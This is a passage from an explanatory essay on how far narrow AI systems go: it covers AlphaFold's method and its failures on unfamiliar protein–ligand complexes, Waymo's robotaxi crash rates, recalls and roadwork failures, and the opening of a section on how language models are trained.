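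These systems became more capable while the part people must write became simpler. The trained systems themselves became more complex, and they probably contain much of the detail that Hanson thought necessary. The two men can both be right about this, but it matters a good deal for Hanson's larger argument, because he expected detail to accumulate slowly as many people supplied it. In Go, a machine produced the detail itself in days, because the rules let it generate unlimited practice. Language models later gave both sides new evidence, since they have simple designs but depend on huge amounts of human writing.

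Another commenter in the 2017 discussion took a position closer to the threshold view, treating general reasoning about messy real situations as a discrete research target. Reaching it would take many insights, but the abilities would arrive together, and the work along the way might yield few useful by-products. The commenter argued from evolution, which never selected people for physics, chemistry or programming, though people can do all three. A research group would therefore be unlikely to build a human-level chemist well before a human-level engineer. The toolbox is one answer to this, because a set of partial tools could also serve all of those fields.

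The claim about by-products does not hold up well when applied to game-playing AI. In 2022 DeepMind reported that a version of MuZero was controlling the compression of some YouTube videos and reduced the amount of data by about 4% at the same quality. In 2023 AlphaDev, a descendant of AlphaZero, found faster routines for sorting short lists, which programmers then added to a standard C++ library. In both cases the researchers recast a practical problem as a game with a score that a computer could calculate. The commenter could fairly answer that such programs were never on the path to general reasoning, so their by-products are not evidence of how many that path would have. That answer would save the claim about general reasoning, but the commenter would also have to accept that a good deal of useful work lies off the path.

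## Protein structure: learning one field from its data

AlphaGo Zero could make its own training data because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most of science has no rules that determine the right answer in this way. To find a protein's shape, someone has to purify the protein, often crystallize it, and measure it with X-rays, which can take years and sometimes fails. Protein structure is therefore a harder test of what a narrow system can do, because each answer has to come from a slow and difficult experiment.

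A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the residues cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that, after decades of effort, experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins.

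### Levinthal's estimate

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a chain could take. He counted 450 adjustable angles in a protein of 150 residues. Setting each to the nearest tenth of a radian (about six degrees) gave him some $10^{300}$ configurations. A gentler version of the estimate allows each residue only three positions, in a chain of 100:

$$3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$$

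A computer that checked ten trillion shapes a second would need about $10^{27}$ years, and the universe is only about $10^{10}$ years old. Faster hardware hardly helps, for the same reason as in the maze.

Levinthal's point was about proteins, not computers. Proteins often fold within seconds, so they cannot be trying shapes at random, and something must guide them. A large search space makes blind search hopeless, but the answer may still be easy to find another way. A child can sort a pack of 52 cards in a few minutes, even though it has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, far more than the lower estimate for a protein.

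Before AlphaFold, researchers mostly predicted a protein's structure by either modeling the physical forces or copying the structure of a known relative. Since 1994 they have compared methods in CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that other laboratories are still working out. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable.

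### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the DeepMind program that changed this. AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for similar sequences from other organisms. It lines them up in rows, so each column holds the same position in the protein across many species.

These relatives are evidence of how a protein folds because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over millions of years, even if they are far apart along the chain. Suppose one residue has a positive charge and the other a negative charge, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the first AlphaFold, from 2018,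 already relied on these paired changes.

A small example shows how strong the clue can be. Suppose half the species have a positive residue at position 12 and half a negative one, and the same is true of position 47. If the positions varied independently, each of the four combinations would turn up in a quarter of the species. If only the two combinations with opposite charges turn up, half the time each, then the mutual information between the positions is

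$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = 2 \times 0.5 \times \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.25} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

One bit means that the charge at position 12 completely determines the charge at position 47, while independent positions would score zero. Earlier programs calculated statistics of roughly this kind. AlphaFold 2 instead gives the whole alignment to a neural network, which learned during training how to interpret it.

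Alongside the alignment, the network keeps a table with a cell for every pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues needs 90,000 cells, each with 128 numbers that encode how the two residues relate in space. A part of the network called the Evoformer updates the alignment and the table together in 48 rounds. Paired changes in the alignment alter the table, and the table affects how much weight each part of the alignment gets.

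The table also has to describe something that could exist in three dimensions. For any residues A, B and C, the distances must satisfy

$$d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$$

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If A is 6 Å from B, and B is 8 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 14 Å apart. The designers therefore made the network update each cell using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to, but they did not program in this limit itself.

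This table simplifies a protein much as the underground diagram simplifies the city. When a program describes a chain by its angles, a small change to one angle near the start moves everything after it, so the program can assess almost nothing until it has set all the angles. With a table of pairs, it can work out separately, for many pairs, whether the two parts lie close together.

The final part, the structure module, turns the table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move independently of its neighbors, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them over eight rounds. It then sets the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The program feeds its results back in for three more passes and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100.

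People built a good deal into this design, including the use of evolutionary relatives, the triangles, standard bond lengths, and the fact that rotating a whole protein doesn't change its structure. The program can also use known structures of related proteins. But nobody wrote a formula for hydrogen bonds, which hold much of a fold together. The program learned to handle them in training, where it also learned the link between paired changes and distance. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, reports that the training set consisted of roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had solved over 50 years. DeepMind added the program's own most confident predictions for other sequences.

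### The CASP14 result and its uses

AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth CASP in 2020. The main measure there, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% of its residues inside those limits scores 89.5. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organizers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. The contest ranked teams by adding up how many standard deviations each team scored above the average on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

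The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, now offers over 260 million predictions online, including thousands of viral protein complexes added in September 2026. The 2021 release covered 98.5% of human proteins but gave a confident position for only 58% of their residues. Some of the remaining residues have no fixed shape to predict.

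In ordinary laboratory work, biologists use the predictions to help decide which piece of a protein to produce and how to crystallize it, and crystallographers use them as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data, according to *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026). The predictions have also led to discoveries. In 2024, Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna used a version of AlphaFold to look for partners of proteins on the surface of sperm. It pointed to a protein called Tmem81, and male zebrafish and mice without it turned out to be infertile. The same year, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

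AlphaFold 2 meets all three standards for a substantial advance (benchmarks, scientific results and use), even though it can only predict protein structures.

### AlphaFold 3 and its successors

Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structure of the protein and the ligand together, which is called co-folding. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. It relies less on the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins than AlphaFold 2 did.

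In early results on a standard test set, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position, the usual criterion for success, about 81% of the time without being told where the pocket was. The best earlier method achieved 38% (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). Other groups soon built similar programs, including Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2.

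In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, announced a proprietary system called IsoDDE. In May the research organization Biohub (2026) released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures and ESMFold2, which uses a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub reports that it used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and that laboratory tests confirmed the binding. These results are self-reported, though laboratory binding is harder to fake than a benchmark score.

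### Physics, or patterns near the training data?

A program could predict protein structures well because it has learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or because most new proteins resemble known ones. Ordinary tests can't distinguish between these explanations, since the program would score well on familiar proteins either way.

Masters and colleagues separated them by altering CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, at the 11 residues that touch the ATP. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that held the ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. In a third they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They gave these sequences to four co-folding programs and also ran physical simulations to check how the ATP should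 behave.

| Binding site of CDK2 | Probability that ATP stays bound, in simulation | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | ATP in its usual place |
| All glycine | 0.42 | ATP in its usual place |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | ATP still in the pocket (two programs) or displaced but still near it |
| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | ATP still in the original site |

In some of the predictions, atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible. The researchers then repeated the alterations on 285 protein–ligand complexes with AlphaFold 3 alone. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 still placed the ligand in its original position in 42% to 52% of cases, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins. The alterations therefore had some effect, but far less than they should have.

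The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP stayed bound to the glycine version 42% of the time in the simulation. The programs also can't report that a ligand doesn't bind. They have to place it somewhere, and can signal doubt only through a low confidence score. But the phenylalanine result is hard to excuse, and so is high confidence in a physically impossible pose. Masters and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because a program looking up relatives of the altered protein probably finds the same ones as before, so much of its input hasn't changed.

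Feldman and colleagues found something similar in whole proteins. They altered between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing changes that should do the most damage. With 40% of the residues altered, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. They compared each prediction with the program's earlier one rather than with an experiment, so they did not measure what the altered proteins do, though many would probably not fold at all.

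Evolution offers a likely explanation. Related natural proteins often differ in more than half of their residues and keep the same fold, so a program that learns from them will learn that large differences in sequence don't affect the fold much. But the databases contain few of the mutations that wrecked a protein, because the organisms that carried them mostly left no descendants to sequence.

A chemist might reasonably care more about new natural proteins than about artificially altered ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes that experimenters published after the programs' training data ended. They scored each complex's similarity to its nearest match in the training data by multiplying how much of the pocket the two share by how closely their ligands overlap in shape and chemistry. A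 complex that shares 80% of the pocket and has a ligand overlap of 50% scores 40 out of 100.

All four programs they tested became steadily less successful as similarity fell. The computational chemist Pat Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes an almost linear decline from the 80–90% success rates that most co-folding papers report. The blogger Dubach puts AlphaFold 3's success rate at roughly 23% for complexes with similarity scores below 20. Published success rates are high because 87% of the complexes in the usual test set have similarity scores above 50.

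Škrinjar and colleagues also checked whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder to predict. They gave a conventional physics-based program each protein's correct shape and pocket location, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. So the difficulty came from unfamiliarity. They also tried a crude method, roughly Chollet's lookup table, that copies the ligand's position from the most similar training example. Where close matches existed, it did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when judged only on the ligand's position.

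*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers had unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands chemically unlike any in its training data.

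The two results are compatible. All of Kim's ligands bind in one pocket, and public databases held structures of up to 326 ligands from the same research effort before training ended. The programs could place a new molecule in a familiar pocket but did badly when the pocket changed. A loop of the protein swings open for some ligands, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of the 20 cases. The programs may be good enough for a chemist improving a drug against a well-studied target, but they are much less help with a new target.

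### Darwiche's argument

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, anticipated much of this in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), before AlphaFold existed. He distinguishes two ways to build an AI system. One, which he calls model-based, is to represent knowledge about the world and reason with it. The other is to fit a function to data, as when students draw a curve through measurements of pressure and volume. He argues that researchers learned more about the problems than about the networks from the success of neural networks, because some abilities that seemed to need reasoning turned out not to.

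Any behavior is a function from inputs to outputs, so the claim would be empty without conditions. Darwiche gives two:

1. The function must be simple enough to have a compact form that a computer can evaluate quickly, without reasoning.
2. People must be able to estimate it from examples, with the data, computing power and statistical methods they have.

He adds that many successes depended on looser standards. Early researchers wanted translations good enough for diplomacy, whereas a web user is happy with the gist of a page.

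Single proteins appear to meet the first condition. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, far fewer than current language models, and typically takes minutes to predict a protein's structure. Darwiche did not count AlphaGo as function fitting because it also searched through possible moves. AlphaFold 2 is a purer case, since it does not generate and compare many candidate shapes. Levinthal's count of possible shapes turned out to be a poor measure of the problem's difficulty, as was the number of card orders in the earlier example.

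The second condition holds for some proteins and not others. The 170,000 structures might not have been enough by themselves, but billions of cheap protein sequences carry indirect evidence about structure. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein. Škrinjar and colleagues think these sequences explain why AlphaFold 2 worked well on unfamiliar proteins, while co-folding programs do poorly on unfamiliar ligands. Drug molecules don't evolve alongside the protein pockets they fit, so no comparable record exists for them.

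Here too, whether a prediction is accurate enough depends on its use. A biologist who wants to know roughly where a protein's active site lies can tolerate errors that would ruin a drug design. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* reports that on a standard test the program got the handedness of small molecules wrong 4.4% of the time. Such errors matter in drug design because a molecule and its mirror image can have quite different effects in the body.

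Darwiche also predicted how fitted functions would fail, using the example of a device in which blowing air into a balloon raises a lever. A function fitted to measurements of the device can predict the lever's height from the amount of air, but not what happens if someone pinches the balloon, because it does not represent the mechanism. Filling CDK2's pocket with phenylalanine is similar to pinching the balloon. However, the distinction between fitting data and representing a mechanism may be less sharp than Darwiche suggests. Škrinjar and colleagues cite an argument that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximation of the energy that governs folding, which would be a rough model of the mechanism that nobody programmed.

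### What the experts supplied

Even so, one can still doubt that a narrow system deserves most of the credit. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, a tribute to AlphaFold written for a medical prize, notes that the system built on decades of experimental work and of statistical methods inspired by biology. Biologists worked out that sequence largely determines structure, which turned a vague question about life into a function with a clear input and output. They deposited their results in a shared archive from 1971 onward and set up a blind contest with an agreed score. In Chollet's terms, the field supplied both the knowledge and the data behind the system's skill. On this view, the advance relied on the biologists' general intelligence.

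This seems right as history, but it doesn't make the program's contribution small. The archive and the contest were open to everyone, and the best experts in the world made slow progress with them for more than twenty years. The learned function supplied something that their general intelligence had not. The separable view is consistent with general minds having done the preparatory work.

It is less clear how many other fields people have prepared so well. DeepMind's plans suggest some doubt about relying on this route alone. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that the company had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other work, some of it on scientific assistants built around its general-purpose model Gemini. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said its strategy for nine years had been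 to give each project one concrete goal, and that this had "evolved". DeepMind could move on partly because AlphaFold had succeeded. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task.

For ligands, researchers are still gathering the data. Boltz-2 trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the public archive but did no better on unfamiliar complexes. IsoDDE may have made more progress. Isomorphic Labs says it more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes, though outsiders can't easily check a proprietary system. Walters's *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* describes OpenBind, a project that aims to produce 500,000 new X-ray structures in five years, about three times as many as were available to train AlphaFold 2.

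## Driving: rare situations on open roads

A driverless car that meets an unfamiliar situation at 40 miles an hour has a second or two to respond, and nobody checks its response before it acts. A chemist using AlphaFold 3 on an unfamiliar protein can test the prediction before relying on it, in case it is wrong.

Driving also lacks most of what made chess and Go manageable. A Go program has a full list of legal moves, but nobody could list everything that happens on roads, such as mattresses falling off vans, loose horses, and bystanders directing traffic. Other road users break the rules and react to the car. A pedestrian may step out if the car slows down, or wait if it keeps going.

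Some people concluded that driving needs something close to general intelligence. Shapiro put vision and robotics on his list of AI-complete fields. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had been promising self-driving cars for years, wrote in July 2021 that generalized self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI", and admitted that he hadn't expected it to be so hard. Chollet was more careful in his 2019 paper. He thought a car that could drive anywhere without help would show "human-level ability in a single broad activity domain", which he ranked above a Go program's skill but below general intelligence. Musk and Chollet were writing about cars that could cope with any road, which the driverless taxis now in service don't attempt.

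### How often a rare situation comes up

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 brings a situation unlike anything in a car's training. A person who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet one every eight years. In a million miles, the expected number is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 10$$

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its cars would encounter about 40 such situations every week. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reasoned the same way in October 2025, when it had one report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

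The share that a car must handle safely depends on the standard. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death. If every mishandled situation caused such a crash, and the car never had one in ordinary driving, then matching people would require a share *s* with

$$10\,(1 - s) \le 0.21, \qquad s \ge 97.9\%$$

That assumption is harsh, because most driving mistakes hurt nobody. If only one mistake in twenty led to a serious injury, the car could mishandle 4.2 of the ten and still match human drivers. A robotaxi company can therefore have an excellent injury record even if its cars make many embarrassing mistakes.

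### How Waymo's cars cope with variety

The newest version of Waymo's cars has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance by timing pulses of laser light. The sensors overlap, so the car can still detect a truck by radar when low sun dazzles its cameras.

The car also compares what it senses with a detailed map of lanes, curbs and signs that Waymo prepared in advance. With a good map, the car doesn't have to work out the layout of each junction as it arrives. The map helps less when roadworks have changed the layout since it was made.

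Learned models then predict what everyone nearby might do. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked van from behind. The model might give a 90% chance that she moves out around it and a 10% chance that she stops. Planning only for the likelier outcome would be dangerous, so the planner looks for a path and speed that are safe in both cases. It has to repeat this many times a second, because her choice depends partly on what the car does.

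Waymo's software gets practice in simulation as well as on roads. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with the cyclist a little faster or the van a little wider, and the software has driven billions of simulated miles. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, built on a Google DeepMind model, that generates scenes its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Practice in simulation resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, except that the simulator only approximates how pedestrians behave, whereas AlphaGo Zero practiced with the exact rules of Go.

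Waymo also limits the task. Its service is Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. At that level, the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Level 5, driving under all conditions, does not exist yet. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads before opening in a new city.

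When a car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers while the car still drives itself. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. With about 43 cars per assistant, the assistants can't be driving them all remotely.

### Tesla's bet on data

Tesla's cars instead use cameras, without lidar or detailed prepared maps. Since 2024, a single learned model has performed most of the processing that turns video into steering and braking, and it is trained on video from cars that Tesla has sold. Such a system could in principle drive on any road, including unmapped ones. By early 2026, Tesla reported that its cars had driven more than 8 billion miles with the system.

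Whether so much data solves the problem of rare situations depends on how many different kinds there are. Take the same total rate of one mile in 100,000, divide it equally among *K* kinds, and let each kind come up once in *m* miles on average. After *M* miles, the number of kinds that the fleet has never met is about

$$K e^{-M/m}$$

| Kinds of rare situation | Each comes up once in | Never met after 271 million miles | Never met after 8 billion miles |
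|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 66 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 7,600 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion miles | 97,300 | 44,900 |

The smaller figure is roughly the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. In the middle row, Tesla's fleet would have encountered almost all the rare situations and Waymo's only a quarter. In the last row, both companies would need a system that can handle situations it has never encountered. Nobody knows which row is closest to real roads. The calculation also overstates how much data helps, since a fleet can drive past something strange without anyone noticing that the footage is worth learning from.

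For most of Tesla's miles, a person at the wheel was responsible for taking over, so those miles provide little evidence of how the car would do alone. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's two-seat Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). IIHS notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies don't, so no one can calculate the other companies' crash rates.

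### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the company had passed 300 million driverless miles in total by late October.

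Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles in five areas up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA and include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records in the same areas. Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for crashes with any injury because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction for underreporting, that figure would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

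The reductions vary by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 88 and 169. This makes sense if careful driving prevents most collisions at intersections but does less to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

A company's assessment of its own safety invites doubt, so the IIHS study by Eric Teoh and colleagues is useful. They took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself reported. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco,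 and in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 300 million miles is too few for a firm comparison. Waymo's serious-injury figure rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Both studies also leave out freeways, which have given Waymo a lot of trouble. Waymo's comparison excludes them, and the IIHS data end before Waymo opened freeways to passengers in 2025.

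### Where the cars have failed

A stopped school bus with flashing lights is not unusual, and Waymo's cars recognized it, but some of them drove past. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains that the software had one rule to stay put for a loading bus and another to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The two rules worked together until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. The software in some cars then classified them as being in the bus's way, and they drove on. People know that traffic stops for a school bus because children may run out, so they can tell which rule should take priority.

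Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025. But in January 2026 a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus, so people do not set a very high standard here. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

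Two other failures also happened after the sensors had worked. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the interim remedy was to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places where floods were likely. In the other failure, a car stopped when a police officer told it to, but then something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the recall filings, says the car moved off once the junction looked clear and hit another vehicle. A person would normally assume the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait.

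Freeway roadworks have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, and on May 18 seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company updated the cars and returned to freeways in late June.

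In early November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state acted because the incidents had continued after Waymo's corrections. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and was still working on a remedy when it announced another recall on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

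The cars failed in groups because they all ran the same software. One human driver may misread a row of cones that the next reads correctly, but these cars all share the same weaknesses, much as every copy of KataGo misjudged the same rings of stones. Shared software also means that a working correction reaches every car within days.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a different sort of group failure. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. A commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford's center on law and technology, adds that some robotaxis blocked others,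 and that freeing them is difficult when the system treats each car as independent.

A surge in requests for remote help explains the backlog. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes a minute, 17 assistants can keep up. If a power cut raises that to ten requests per car, the company needs 167. The earlier calculation was based on rare situations arriving one at a time, but a power cut causes thousands of them at once.

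### A hundred hours against a million

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo was still working up to highways and snow after its cars had logged millions of hours. Sample efficiency is the technical term for how little practice a learner needs. According to the post, some people regard it as more or less the same as intelligence, and Chollet's definition of intelligence comes close to that.

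Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public. At an average of 20 mph, that is a million hours, or 10,000 times the teenager's practice, not counting simulation. Counting every mile Waymo has driven to date would exaggerate the gap, since most of those miles were paid work by cars that could already drive.

But the teenager has spent sixteen years learning about the world before she first drives. At 14 waking hours a day, that is about 82,000 hours, and a million hours is only 12 times as many. She spent very little of that time on driving, but she learned that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it and that police officers expect people to obey them. Her advantage is that she can apply what she learned elsewhere to driving, an ability Waymo's cars lacked when they encountered the flood and the hidden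 officer.

American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as adult drivers, while Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver. Even after a teenager has learned to drive well, nobody can copy her skill into 3,000 other teenagers overnight. A company can copy its software into all its cars, so a million hours of practice may be reasonable if it only has to be done once.

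### What the limits buy

This could be seen as a large advance by a narrow system, or as a more modest one that Waymo achieved by narrowing the task and keeping people available to help. The second description is largely true. Waymo restricted where the cars went when they couldn't handle floods, and took them off freeways when they couldn't handle roadworks. In a hard case, the car's best move is often to stop and request help from people in an office in Michigan, so the service still relies on human general intelligence. This works well on city streets, where stopping usually causes only a short delay, but badly on freeways, where stopping is dangerous, or when every car needs help at once.

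The service is also expensive. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard adds that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Still, the limits don't explain away the safety record, because Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, and human taxi drivers mostly stay in one city too. A better explanation is that safety on ordinary streets depends less on understanding strange situations than one would think. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, points out that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. A machine without these problems can avoid many crashes even if it is worse than a tired adult at working out what a row of cones means.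 These cars are therefore safer than human drivers on these streets, but that isn't evidence that they understand roads as people do.

This counts against the threshold view's claim that little of comparable value comes before general reasoning, since hundreds fewer injury crashes is a substantial gain by most standards. But the view also predicts that failures will continue, and the failures involving roadworks and school buses, even after repeated corrections, fit that prediction well.

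Waymo appears to want some generality too. In December 2025 it said its driving model includes a component trained with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. If the cars turn out to need that component to handle unusual cases, Musk will have been partly right about what driving requires, although the ability will have come from a model Google did not build for driving.

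## Language models: more data and a wider range of tasks

Gemini is a language model, a program that developers first train to guess the next word of a text. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of the same kind, and people use them to write software, translate letters, check contracts and work through physics problems. Developers did not train a separate program for each of these jobs. When they give a language model more text and more weights, it also gets better at tasks they never had in mind, whereas longer training made DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero better only at Go.

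This makes language models a difficult case for the separable view. AlphaFold 2 could remain limited to proteins indefinitely, because nothing in its training prepared it for other tasks. But if each larger language model can do a wider range of tasks than the last, language models might fall short of general intelligence only temporarily.

### Guessing the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have been more likely. The penalty for each guess, called the loss, is

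$$\ell = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of 1% costs 4.6. A model's loss on a body of text is the average over all the tokens in it.

Predicting the next word well takes many different skills, because people write about nearly everything. A model needs a fact to predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is" and arithmetic to predict what follows "17 × 24 =". It needs French to continue an English translation of a French paragraph, and it needs to keep track of the plot to predict the murderer's name when the inspector reveals it in a detective story. Because these skills lower the loss, training favors weights that provide them, even though no one specifies the skills in advance.

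Memorizing also lowers the loss. A model that has been trained on "17 × 24 = 408" often enough can complete the line without being able to multiply, much like Chollet's lookup table, so the loss on that line doesn't show whether the model has memorized the answer or learned to multiply.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

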